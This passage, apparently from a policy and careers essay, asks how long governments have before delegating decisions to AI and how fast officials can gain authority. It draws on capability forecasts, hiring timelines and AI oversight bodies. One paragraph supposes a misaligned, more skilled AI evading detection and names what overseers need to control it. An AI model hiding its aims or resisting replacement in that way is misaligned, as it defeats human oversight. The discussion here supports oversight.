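This reply gets weaker as the systems get better. Suppose two AI systems check 1,000 claims for fraud, one is right 95% of the time and the other 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 140 claims, and the better system will be right on about 95 of those, or 68%. An official who settles the disagreements improves on the better system only if she is right more than 68% of the time. If the systems improve to 99.9% and 99%, they will disagree on only about 11 claims, and she will have to be right more than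 91% of the time.

She might manage that by visiting the claimant's home and finding information neither system had, but probably not by rereading the same file. An agency therefore wastes its reviewers if it keeps them at their screens, because human judgement is most useful where people can get independent evidence.

Another reply is that the law often requires an accountable person. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that the way administrative patent judges were appointed did not allow them to make final decisions for the government. It therefore let the head of the patent office, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, review their rulings. The same reasoning would make it hard for a federal agency to give software the final word on important decisions.

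But the patent office's head doesn't have to review each ruling, and has reviewed only a small share of them. Courts might accept a similar arrangement for AI, with one senior official who could in theory reverse any of a million decisions a year. Legislatures can also change many of these requirements, and a law that guarantees somebody a job doesn't ensure that the person will be good at it.

An expert in that job can still make a difference. The top official in each British department answers personally to Parliament for its spending, and can refuse to approve a payment unless a minister orders it in writing. Richard Heaton did this in 2015 over a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Ministers ordered the payment, and the charity closed within weeks. Heaton's refusal made it clear that ministers had made the decision after being warned.

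The strongest reply is legitimacy, because it doesn't depend on people being more accurate than software. Citizens may reasonably want to be governed by people they can vote out, even if software would make fewer mistakes. This supports keeping elected politicians in charge, with enough independent experts for them to change course. It is a much weaker reason to keep an official who only checks arithmetic. Voters could also choose to let AI run a service, as long as they could later change their minds.

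The objection holds for many individual decisions if the AI is both more skilled than people and well aligned. It fails when the government is unsure about the AI's aims, because a misaligned system would be harder to catch if it were more skilled. The people who resolve that uncertainty need access to the AI, evidence it can't alter and the power to replace it, but they don't need to outperform it at every task.

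### How long governments may have

METR measures AI progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month of one person's work by about September 2027 and a year's work by about September 2028.

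METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure time horizons come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and clear measures of success. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do any job for 27 hours. The tasks are closer to what a new employee or freelancer could do than to the daily work of someone who knows the organisation well. Experienced officials have that knowledge, so they may keep their advantage longer than the 27-hour figure suggests.

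The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the doubling continues, an error that size would move the dates by only about four months.

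However, one tenfold increase in task length may be harder for AI than another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

The biggest challenge comes from data on AI at work inside the companies that make it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares this data with extrapolations of METR's chart. One extrapolation gives a task length of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for tasks its models complete 80% of the time (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The 26.7 hours is reconstructed from other benchmark scores, not measured by METR, and critics have replied that some of the companies' real tasks may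 be impossible. Still, work in a ministry is probably more like the messy tasks in Naam's data than METR's tidy ones.

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect very capable AI soon but define it differently. Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

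In November 2026, Digg reported that Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%. He has used that term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Such a system could do a clerk's desk work, while the one Hassabis describes could also rival the best experts in the table. Both men helped build a company that sells AI, so they have unusual knowledge and an obvious commercial interest.

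*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues on the *AI 2027* team, forecasts even faster change. It says 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on than the best human researchers. It puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check that estimate because of Anthropic's redactions. Three months earlier, the team's most bullish member gave even odds of such a researcher before 2029, so the forecast could easily change again.

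These forecasts don't cover when governments will hand decisions over to AI. Civilian agencies have been slow to adopt AI, and could stay years behind what it can do. Governments' own plans may be a better guide to timing. The UAE, for instance, wants half its federal services to use AI agents by April 2028.

### How long it takes to gain authority

Government hiring is slow by comparison. The US federal government takes about 100 days on average to hire someone, according to the Office of Personnel Management. A top-secret clearance took about eight months in late 2024, even leaving out the slowest tenth of cases, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Someone who applied for an intelligence job in January 2027 and completed these steps in sequence could start secret work around December. Legg estimates that minimal AGI will probably exist by then.

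Promotion takes longer. US officials generally have to spend at least a year in each grade before moving up. Someone with a master's degree often starts at grade GS-9 and would need at least five years to reach GS-15, the top of the ordinary scale. Most people take much longer or never get there.

Suppose a lawyer joins a benefits agency in January 2027. If she needs two years to gain influence, she will be drafting the terms of AI contracts by January 2029. That is more than a year after Legg's date and within the period when Hassabis expects AGI. If she needs five years, she will be running the team that decides which services use AI by January 2032. If she needs eight, she will be advising the minister in January 2035. By then the agency may have been using AI to decide claims for years, and may have nobody left who could decide them instead.

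Work done before delegation can have a lasting effect even if the person doing it is junior. If the agency signs a five-year contract in 2028, a clause that gives it the decision logs will protect it until 2033. Asking for the same clause in 2030 would be harder, because the supplier would know the agency couldn't easily leave. A legal limit similarly stays in force unless someone musters the votes to remove it.

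The case against concentrating on early work is that good rules need powerful people to enforce them. Robodebt went ahead even though government lawyers had warned that it was unlawful. A senior official willing to stop the scheme in 2016 would have done more good than another legal warning. Rules written early may also not fit later technology. A 2024 contract that carefully limited chatbots might not mention AI agents.

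To compare the two strategies with rough numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that the agency delegates its main decisions before 2029, a 30% chance from 2029 to 2031, a 20% chance from 2032 to 2034, and a 20% chance later or never. The lawyer would have a 70% chance of gaining influence before delegation if she needed two years, 40% if she needed five and 20% if she needed eight.

If only influence before delegation counted, the job advising the minister would have to be 3.5 times as influential as the contract job to be worth the wait. It probably is that influential. But if only one in ten people who aim for that job get it, it would have to be 35 times as influential. The comparison assumes that influence is worthless after delegation, which is too pessimistic for an agency that has kept its staff and can still end its contracts.

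### Shortcuts, and their risks

Experts from outside government can gain authority much faster. Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to the forerunner of Britain's AI Security Institute in October 2023 and became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. In September 2026 the government made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is an exception and brought years of experience with her, but her career shows that technical knowledge can substitute for time in the civil service.

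Authority of this kind has been easy to lose in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the government, hired a director in April 2026 who lasted only days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the centre's parent body became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name since 2023.

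The US center for AI safety receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each specialist cost $250,000, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

The American centre has also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that politicians could tone down the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee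 voted in June to advance a bill that would write the centre into law. That could give its staff more security, though a law alone wouldn't make a president listen to them.

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind the podcast, has focused since 2025 on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. In *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025), its co-founder Benjamin Todd listed "getting things done in government" among the skills likely to become more valuable. He has also urged people to consider moving soon into work on AI risks, because he thinks the next few years could be decisive.

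This advice depends on forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon, which critics such as Naam dispute. If the critics are right, someone who gives up legal training to take a junior policy job in 2027 may regret it by 2035. Others have questioned whether joining an organisation brings any influence over it. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should stop advertising jobs at OpenAI because the company had not earned the trust this required. Someone considering a job at the American testing centre should ask similar questions about who reads its reports and whether it may publish them.

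Someone unsure about the forecasts is safer taking a job that involves real contracts or tests in the first year than one that becomes useful only after several promotions. That early work would also teach skills a senior official would need in 2035 if change turned out to be slow. But such jobs are scarce, and someone already close to a senior post would usually do more good by staying to take it.
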